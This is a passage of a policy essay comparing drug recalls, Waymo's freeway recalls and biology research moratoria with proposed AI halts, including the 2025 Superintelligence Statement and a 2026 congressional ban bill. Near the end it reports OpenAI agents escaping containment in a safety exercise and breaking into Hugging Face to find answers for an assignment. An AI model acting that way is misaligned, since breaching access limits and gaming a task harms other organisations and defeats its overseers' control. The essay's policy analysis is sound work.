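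The FDA allowed natalizumab back in June 2006, for relapsing multiple sclerosis only and not in combination with other treatments for the disease. By then reviewers had gone back over all the patients who had received the drug in trials, which could show whether the three cases of PML were the first of many. The FDA's advisers had also weighed the risk of fatal PML against the benefit of the treatment. According to *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics*, the drug's return also required a prominent warning on the label and the enrolment of both prescribers and patients in a programme called TOUCH.

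More patients did develop PML after that. Worldwide, about 4 in 1,000 people treated with natalizumab have had it, and 70 to 75% of them survive, which works out at roughly one death per 1,000 patients. That rate is at the top of the range that led the health secretary to suspend phenformin, although the two figures may cover different lengths of treatment. Natalizumab is still in use, partly because it is a potent treatment for a disabling disease and partly because doctors have learned which patients are most at risk. The risk is below 0.1 per 1,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus, but as much as 23 per 1,000 for those who have the antibodies, have taken immunosuppressants before, and have been on natalizumab for more than two years. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* identifies gaps in the system, as some doctors never test for the antibodies and nobody requires them to report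 the results.

The halt therefore ended once the FDA understood the risk well enough to manage it, although the risk remained. If Biogen Idec had faced the 2023 open letter's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", it could never have brought the drug back. For sixteen months, the halt also deprived people with multiple sclerosis of a treatment that many of them would have accepted at the known risk.

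### The usual delay

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that makers or regulators withdrew, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of a side effect to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Rofecoxib's withdrawal four years after the VIGOR trial was therefore fairly ordinary.

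Some of that delay is reasonable. In 71% of cases the best evidence at the time of withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. A regulator that pulled every drug after its first bad case report would remove many harmless ones. But Onakpoya and colleagues found that the time from report to withdrawal was no shorter when harm was reported sooner after launch, so better detection alone was not enough. Their sample may also make the system look quicker than it is, because it leaves out harmful drugs that nobody has withdrawn yet.

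Withdrawals were slow and also varied between countries. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. When one government halts a product, people in other countries often remain exposed to it. This is likely to be even more true of software, which crosses borders more easily than pills.

### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Product law already applies to some AI. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. In 2026 it carried out one recall from start to finish and began another.

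NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety agency, describes a recall of self-driving cars. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The company stopped freeway driving, decided on a recall on 8 June, began installing new software on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June. By 29 June all 3,871 affected cars had the new version. Waymo could update every car itself because it owned them all, whereas a conventional carmaker has to write to owners and rely on them to visit a garage.

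The repair did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In another incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", almost the same phrase that drug law uses. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides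 in every other state too, but kept operating on city streets.

Later that month Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished updating the software to fix this before it filed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no repair for that problem yet, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

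According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and nothing collided in the closed-lane incidents, so both the company and the state acted on near misses. This partly answers the complaint that product regulation has to wait for victims. The halt also covered only one kind of road. Waymo could object that the halt makes people less safe, since some passengers will now take the freeway with a human driver, and by its own figures its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. But that figure is an average over all kinds of driving, so it is weak evidence that the cars are safe around a construction crew in a closed lane.

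Waymo's June recall report attributes the May incidents partly to software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Someone using the successor framing might call that a machine pursuing the wrong goal. The regulator treated it as a defect, which was all the law required for a recall.

Updating a product's software is a weaker remedy than withdrawing the product, because the update may not work. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars to update their software. The cars would stop for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it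 had installed the new software.

### When a recall is enough

A recall accepts that some people will come to harm before anyone acts. Roughly,

loss before withdrawal = harm per user per month × number of users × months until somebody detects the harm and acts.

For rofecoxib, APPROVe's excess of 0.72 events per 100 patient-years is 0.0006 events per user per month. If the 80 million users took the drug for three months each on average, that rate gives 144,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events over 240 million user-months. *Early Identification* gives a much higher figure, a potential 1.3 million, by applying the trial's overall excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. This assumes that the average user took the drug for more than two years, as the trial patients did, which seems unlikely for a painkiller. Both calculations also assume that the risk is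 the same for every user and from the first month. If sales were steady, withdrawing the drug soon after VIGOR would have prevented about 100,000 of the 144,000 events in the lower estimate.

The same calculation applies to software. A chatbot with 100 million users that seriously harmed one in a million each month, perhaps through bad medical advice, would harm 100 people a month. If the developer took six months to notice and switch it off, the total would be 600. Doing so within a week would reduce that to about 23. People may disagree about whether this harm is acceptable in exchange for the benefits to other users, but it is limited, and faster detection reduces it.

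This reasoning depends on three conditions. The first is that people can detect the harm; otherwise the number of months has no upper limit. Rofecoxib's harm nearly went undetected. If a chatbot slightly worsened the judgement of everyone who used it, that harm might not be detected at all, because there would be no unaffected group to compare its users with.

Relying on recalls also requires that the harm done before detection be limited to a tolerable level. Suppose that the chatbot harms nobody in ordinary use, but that each month one user in ten billion succeeds in using it to start an epidemic that kills a million people. With 100 million users, the chance of an epidemic is 1% a month. The average loss is 10,000 deaths a month, yet there is an 89% chance that a whole year passes without a single death. The first evidence of the danger would be an epidemic, and a recall at that point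 could prevent only later ones. Near misses would help, as they did with Waymo, if the developer could spot failed attempts in its records and act on them. Otherwise, the developer has to check for the danger before release.

The third condition is that the harm ends when the product is withdrawn. If people stop taking rofecoxib, the drug causes no new heart attacks, and a Waymo that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

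| Case | Can people detect the harm? | Is the loss bounded before then? | Does removal end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | Only with a placebo group | Yes, but it was large | Yes |
| Natalizumab | Yes, from three cases | Yes | Yes, apart from patients already infected |
| Waymo on freeways | Yes, from near misses | Yes | Yes |
| AI model on the developer's servers | Often, from usage records | Not if it gives real help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes, unless somebody has stolen a copy |
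| AI model with published weights | Less often, since the developer has no usage records | Not if it gives real help with weapons of mass destruction | No |

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are its parameters, stored as a file that anyone with suitable chips can run. A developer that finds a dangerous fault can delete the file from its website, but it has no list of who downloaded it, and their copies work without contacting the developer.

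Most products do little harm after a recall, and that harm shrinks with time. When the FDA terminates permission for a drug's trials, federal rules in the eCFR require the sponsor to end them and to recall or otherwise dispose of all unused supplies. The sponsor can do this because it knows where it sent the supplies, and any pills it misses will eventually expire. Model weights don't expire, and anyone with a copy can make any number of perfect new ones.

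To include this, the formula needs a second term for harm after the recall: harm per user per month × the number of users who carry on × the months they continue. For a hosted model, this term is zero once the developer switches the model off. But suppose a published model has 10 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each month. If the developer takes six months to find the fault, the model harms 60 people before the recall. If half the users then ignore the recall, it harms another five people a month, or 60 more within a year. The total keeps growing for as long as people use their copies.

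The sum is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats people who keep using a recalled model as average users. A hospital or a bank would probably delete the model. Someone who wanted it for fraud or for help with a pathogen would keep it, and might value it more once it became hard to get. They could also avoid a repair. Waymo was able to put new software in every car, but someone who has downloaded a model can decline the update or retrain the model to remove any safeguards.

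A recall of published weights would still do some good. Download sites and law-abiding companies would mostly comply, and many ordinary users move to newer models anyway. Some harms also fade as people adapt. Programmers can fix the kind of security flaw a model is good at finding, for example, but workable instructions for growing a virus stay dangerous for much longer.

None of this requires a model with aims of its own. A file that sits on a disk until a person runs it breaks the third condition, and so does a stolen copy of a model that the developer never meant to release. Meta, for example, could not retrieve LLaMA after it leaked in March 2023.

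Publishing a model's weights also lets outside researchers examine it and keeps users from depending on one company, so publication should not be banned altogether just because a recall is impossible. The impossibility of a recall is still a good reason to require approval beforehand, as drug law does, and one of the better arguments for licensing AI models. But regulators sometimes approve harmful products. About 4% of new drugs later leave the market because of serious effects that the trials missed, and natalizumab's fatal side effect came to light three months after the FDA approved it. Drug regulators can tolerate such errors because they can withdraw the drug afterwards. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so a developer that wants to publish them should have to provide stronger evidence of safety than one that keeps its model on its own servers. It could gather some of that evidence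 by offering the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, watching for harm while it can still switch the model off.

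## Research moratoria in biology

Biologists have sometimes accepted stricter limits than drug law sets and stopped laboratory experiments before anyone was harmed. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, cited this history as proof that society can pause a dangerous technology. In a footnote, it listed four examples: human cloning, human germline modification (changing genes that children inherit), gain-of-function research (giving a microbe new or stronger abilities) and eugenics.

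Eugenics, human cloning, germline editing and gain-of-function research have little in common. Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, was government policy in many countries, and most gave it up only after sterilising large numbers of people. Many countries forbid cloning people and editing embryos meant for birth, mainly because of the danger to the child and moral objections to designing people. After the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, a court sent him to prison. Some opponents of germline editing also fear it could create a superior class of humans, which is close to the successor framing. Gain-of-function research is the closest match to AI under the hazard framing, because an altered virus can escape, copy itself and reach people who had no part in the experiment.

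The footnote in the Future of Life Institute's letter omits the best-known halt in biology, the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. Yet the letter cites the "Asilomar AI Principles", named after the conference centre where biologists agreed to end that moratorium.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was making such molecules with DNA from SV40, a tumour virus. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about tumour genes getting into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work. In 1973 other researchers put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked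 and multiplied. Several scientists then asked the National Academy of Sciences to intervene.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and nine others, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, the paper asked only for care. The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

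*E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The scientists who called for a moratorium argued that a gene inserted in one laboratory might therefore spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects, an argument that did not require bacteria to have aims.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine everyone complied. The library calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* identifies a forerunner in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that might help Germany, but they did not ask anyone to stop experiments.

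In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA research. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead under containment that matched the estimated risk, with stricter standards at the beginning. This was possible largely because biologists realised that they could engineer bacteria that hardly survive outside a laboratory, which might make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The participants still deferred a short list of experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

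The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, issued guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment. At the second biological level, researchers had to use bacteria of which only one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. At the third, they had to confirm that those bacteria were safe by feeding them to animals. A laboratory could therefore check whether it met the standard.

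NIH loosened the rules as experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with a weakened strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of all studies used (Congressional Research Service, 1982). It relaxed the rules further in the early 1980s. Later versions of the guidelines still apply, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce administrative requirements for low-risk work.

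Scientists mostly regulated themselves, though NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored its guidelines. Legislators proposed several laws, but none passed. The moratorium and the guidelines together probably delayed the research by two or three years at most. Some critics think the scientists were regulated too lightly. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes David Baltimore, one of the 1974 signatories, describing Asilomar beforehand as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Biologists who expected Congress to act if they did not had a selfish reason to be careful, which helps to explain why everyone complied but doesn't show that the precautions were a sham.

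### Gain-of-function research since 2011

Recombinant DNA made biologists worry about unintended effects. In gain-of-function research, the experimenter may be trying to produce the dangerous property. Researchers alter a virus to learn which mutations would let it start a pandemic, so that others can watch for those mutations or prepare vaccines.

The dispute began in 2011, when two NIH-funded groups made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. Government advisers argued over whether journals should publish the results. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that the advisers first recommended publication with some details removed, and then had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Researchers stopped this kind of H5N1 work for a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function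 Research*. In 2014, an accident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax. The accident had nothing to do with gain-of-function research, but it weakened confidence in even the best laboratories.

On 17 October 2014 the US government paused new funding only for studies that make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through respiratory droplets, according to HHS's *Deliberative Process and Funding Pause on Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research*. Officials also asked scientists already doing such work to stop until the government had assessed the risks. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that many researchers were unsure how to proceed, while the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the pause "really excellent news".

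The government ended the pause in December 2017, once it had a review framework in place. Officials now examined proposals for experiments expected to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, and weighed the risks against the benefits before funding them. Critics thought this restricted very little. It is also hard to say whether everyone had obeyed the pause, because its scope depended on what an experiment could be expected to produce. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a dispute over hybrid coronaviruses built in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who then ran NIH's infectious disease institute, testified that the experiments did not meet the pause's definition. Some of the hybrids later proved more harmful to mice with human genes, and critics, including U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, dispute his account.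 The dispute is about the pause's definition and does not show that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

A stricter policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The office missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

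The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is a funding ban with no end date. It lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund work that could seriously damage society and that seeks or substantially risks one of these outcomes. If a project only potentially falls under the ban, an independent board must first be satisfied that it will not. A scientist who finds that a project may have come under the ban must stop work at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

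The old suspension continues in the meantime. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had flagged would stay paused until the review board and NIH's own detailed rules were in place. Those rules were due on 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still shows them as pending. Some projects have therefore waited about eighteen months for officials to write a procedure, a risk with any halt that lasts until rules exist.

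虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, counts 40 projects stopped in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a rule about catastrophic outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks and that the country should invest in safer facilities instead. Even Lipsitch has doubts about this version, and says in Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". These complaints are mainly about breadth. The 2014 pause named three groups of viruses, whereas the 2026 ban covers any biological agent and leaves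 scientists to judge what counts as serious damage.

### Mirror bacteria

The 2026 policy also bars funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, all such molecules would have the opposite form.

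In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against building one. Some of them had wanted to. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells herself before deciding that they might do irreversible damage, as Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue step by step:

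- Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the handedness of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting-up that normally lets an immune system inspect them, and did not reliably provoke antibodies.
- The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them.
- Enough nutrients without any handedness exist in nature, and inside animals, for mirror bacteria to grow.
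- No antibiotic or resistant crop could reach every ecosystem fast enough to stop them once they had spread.

"Confronting risks of mirror life" finds that lethal infections from mirror bacteria cannot be ruled out in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. It concludes that nobody should make these bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also proposes prohibiting some of the last steps toward making them, such as building a complete mirror genome, but not research on individual mirror molecules, because that research may lead to useful drugs.

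They also reject the solution that ended the 1974 moratorium. Scientists could engineer a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or a mistake might undo the safeguard, and someone could fairly easily remove it on purpose. The proposed ban therefore covers even crippled strains.

The case against creating mirror bacteria loses nothing under the substitution test, because it includes no claim about an independent actor. A bacterium has no aims and deceives nobody, yet the harm Adamala and colleagues describe is on the scale of many AI takeover scenarios. A demand for an open-ended, worldwide ban can therefore rest on the hazard framing alone, but its supporters must show that the hazard can spread by itself, that existing defences would fail, that containment is unreliable, and that the benefits are small or available by other means. Adamala and colleagues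 argue all four points. The last is the hardest to apply to AI, because mirror bacteria might help to manufacture certain drugs that chemists can make without them, whereas a ban on frontier AI would give up benefits that many people expect to be very large.

The ban on mirror life has so far required researchers to give up little, since its proponents think mirror life is at least a decade away. According to 虎嗅网, not all scientists agree that now is the right time for a ban, and no government has yet passed a law against mirror life.

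### What carries over to AI

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain of function, 2014 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New experiments, no known harm | Ferret studies and laboratory accidents | A forecast |
| Stage | Experiments | Funding for experiments | Research aimed at creation, and key components |
| Reach | Two types of experiment, worldwide | Three groups of viruses, US federal money | Worldwide |
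| Burden of proof | Scientists, to assess or contain the hazard | Government, to assess the risks | Anyone who wants to build one |
| Lifting | Better evidence or containment | A new policy | Compelling evidence of safety |
| Reversibility | Doubtful if the genes spread | None once a pandemic starts | None expected |

The biologists of 1974 were a small community who largely knew one another, depended on the same funder and had little to sell. Genentech, the first company to turn gene splicing into a business, was not founded until 1976. Frontier AI developers compete for customers and investors and do not need grants, so a government cannot stop them by withholding funding. The 2026 pathogen policy likewise does not cover privately funded research, and its drafters acknowledge that covering it would take legislation. The policy also does not apply to purely computational work, even when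 it is used to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern.

Pre-training an AI model needs so many chips that a government could check compliance with a halt at that stage more easily than NIH could have checked every laboratory for gene splicing. Gene splicing needed only ordinary laboratory equipment, so an inspector could hardly have known where to look. But the government would have far more trouble getting companies to agree to a halt.

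The conditions for resuming also differ. Berg and his co-signatories asked for a better assessment of the hazards or adequate containment, and within seven months they had enough of both to resume. The 2023 letter asked for systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but AI developers have no accepted equivalent of biological containment, such as the use of bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory.

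Opponents of a pause can point out that the fears of 1974 turned out to be exaggerated. Supporters can answer that it took only two or three years to find this out. Both are right, but biologists learned it by doing the experiments, under containment that they relaxed as the results came in. An indefinite halt to all recombinant DNA work would have left the fears in place, with much less evidence to test them. This favours a staged return to work wherever contained experiments are safe enough to run. The same approach doesn't help with mirror bacteria, because Adamala and colleagues think making them would be too dangerous even under containment.

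## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the 2026 bill to ban it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no end date, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable. Eleven months later, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would write the prohibition into law but omit the conditions for lifting it.

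### The Statement and its signatories

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reprints the statement's short preamble, which explains what the signatories oppose. The preamble distinguishes "innovative AI tools", which may bring health and prosperity, from the AI that companies hope to build within a decade, which can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It lists concerns that people could become economically obsolete, lose power, freedom, dignity and control, face new threats to national security, or even go extinct.

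The contrast between tools and superintelligence lets people sign the statement without giving up anything they already use. A doctor who relies on AI to read scans, for example, can oppose superintelligence and keep using that software. But the preamble defines superintelligence by what it can do, whereas "tool" usually describes how people use a thing, so the contrast doesn't separate machines that people direct from machines that act on their own. A system that outperformed everyone at everything might still do nothing until somebody asked it a question, and a much weaker model can work unsupervised for days.

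The signatories came from across politics and from many fields outside computer science. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a repost of the launch press release, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65* in autumn 2025. The newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

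The signatories gave different reasons for signing. Bengio wanted systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore objected to autonomous machines "that nobody knows how to control". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, a complaint about products that would apply equally to a social network.

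Stuart Russell, who also signed, denied that the Statement was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. But the prohibition it calls for has no end date, and developers might never meet its conditions, so it could last as long as any ban.

### What the polls measured

With the Statement, the institute released a national US poll in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be mutually exclusive answers to a single question. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, summed up the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That counts everyone who did not support unregulated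 development, including anyone with no opinion, as an opponent of the race.

The wording also made agreement easy, because few people would say that a company should build anything before anyone knows it is safe. The responses show that most Americans put the burden of proof on developers. They are weaker evidence of how much Americans would give up for a prohibition, since the question did not mention any tradeoffs.

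A later poll of 1,004 likely US voters, conducted for the institute on 19 and 20 February 2026, had a sampling error of about three percentage points. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, and more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. The choice of statements probably affects this result more than sampling error does, because people who partly agree with both statements still have to pick one.

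### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The condition about scientific consensus resembles premarket approval for drugs. Developing superintelligence would be prohibited by default, as selling a new drug is, and people who want to proceed would have to supply the evidence. Drug law, however, specifies which agency decides, and that agency can approve a drug while some scientists still object. The Statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a consensus exists. A "broad" consensus might mean a large majority of AI researchers, a report from a national academy or the absence of serious dissent, and the prohibition would end at a different time under each definition.

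Drug law also lets a company make its drug and test it on a few people before applying for approval. The Statement would prohibit *developing* superintelligence, so scientists would have to agree that it was safe before anyone had one to examine. They could study weaker models and mathematical arguments, but they might disagree about whether results from weaker models would apply to superintelligence. The proposed rule for mirror bacteria has the same difficulty, which its supporters accept because they think a single escape could be irreversible.

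"Strong public buy-in" has no counterpart in drug law. The FDA doesn't ask voters whether to allow a new painkiller, and patients can protect themselves by refusing to take it. People couldn't protect themselves from superintelligence that way if it took over most paid work or gave one company more power than a government. The nearest precedents are collective decisions about large technologies. In a 1978 referendum, Austrians narrowly voted against starting up a nuclear power station that had already been built at Zwentendorf. Those voters knew who could vote and what would count as a majority, but the Statement doesn't specify whether it means the American public or the world's, or whether a poll would be enough.

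The institute's own poll gives this condition little support. The 64% wanted to wait for scientific agreement and did not say they wanted a separate veto, so many of them might accept superintelligence once scientists agreed.

The substitution test removes the fear that superintelligence would take control for its own purposes. The worries about jobs, liberty and misuse remain, but the Statement's two conditions don't address them equally well. A company might one day prove that its system obeys every instruction, which would satisfy the demand for control but still leave millions of people without work and the company's owners with extraordinary power. Only the condition about public consent addresses that outcome. A reader who thinks of AI as a machine can therefore support the Statement, but mostly because of the consent condition, which is the less precise of the two. For that reader,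 limits on how companies use their systems could work as well as a ban on building them.

### "Replacement" in the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute's next joint text focused on replacement. A coalition of faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners agreed on it in New Orleans in January 2026 and published it in March. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), it contains 34 principles, grouped under themes such as keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable.

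The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens by describing a "race to replace". It says AI first replaces people as creators, counsellors, carers and companions, and later in most jobs and decisions, while power concentrates in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". It adds that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity itself.

Most of the replacing in the preamble is something people do to other people, though it sounds like the successor framing. An employer replaces a counsellor with a chatbot because the chatbot is cheaper. The chatbot needs no aims for that, and a union can oppose the decision as it would any other layoff. Even the sentence about the fringe concerns people who favour succession, and it does not predict that a machine will bring it about. The language of replacement can therefore unite people who fear a takeover with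 people who fear for their jobs, though they may want different laws.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The announcement followed a July accident at OpenAI, in which more than a thousand of the company's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how the agents broke into the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment.

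The bill permanently bans artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system meets the bill's definition if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The ban also covers systems weaker than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes a clause about any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. Deployment includes use inside a company. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed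 by Casar, Sanders* (2026), are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Alongside the ban, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would do that many in about 29 days. GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with roughly twice that number, according to outside estimates, so the pause would stop work on models well below today's frontier.

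The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Only the government could meet these conditions, so a company could do nothing to end the pause early, and a president who disliked the law could prolong it by appointing nobody to the department. A wait of this kind has already dragged on under the American rules on dangerous pathogens.

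After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also need to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. These steps roughly follow the order of drug regulation, but the bill applies earlier because it requires a plan before the product exists. It therefore also covers training and internal use.

Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also threatens companies with a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The nuclear comparison belongs to the hazard framing because it likens superintelligence to a dangerous material, which has no intentions. But a prosecutor can weigh plutonium,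 and training compute is the only quantity in the bill that anyone can measure as directly.

### One bill, two systems of control

The bill joins a permanent ban to a licensing system, and they rest on different pictures of AI.

| Feature | The Statement | The Act's ban | The Act's pause and licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A forecast | Superhuman performance, the ability to disempower humanity, or a precursor trait | Training compute |
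| Stage | Development | Development, possession, funding and use | Development, then release |
| Burden of proof | Those who want to build it | Prosecutors, to show a violation | The government during the pause, developers afterwards |
| Lifting | Consensus and public consent | Only a new act of Congress | Rules in place, then approval case by case |

Sanders justified the ban partly as a way to stop AI from taking over from humans. In Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he asks whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Other arguments for the bill treat AI as a hazardous industry, much like chemical manufacturing. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that AI might cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and called the models "products". In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation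 to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, the sponsors cite the use of AI to create new viruses and complain that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

The pause and the licences hold up well under the substitution test. Even after the test removes any claim that the OpenAI agents had purposes of their own, a program that breaks into another company's computers to finish an assignment has a dangerous defect. Together, that defect and the risk of engineered viruses are a good reason to inspect models before and after training. The exact length of the pause is harder to defend, since existing agencies might be able to start inspections before a new department had hired all its staff.

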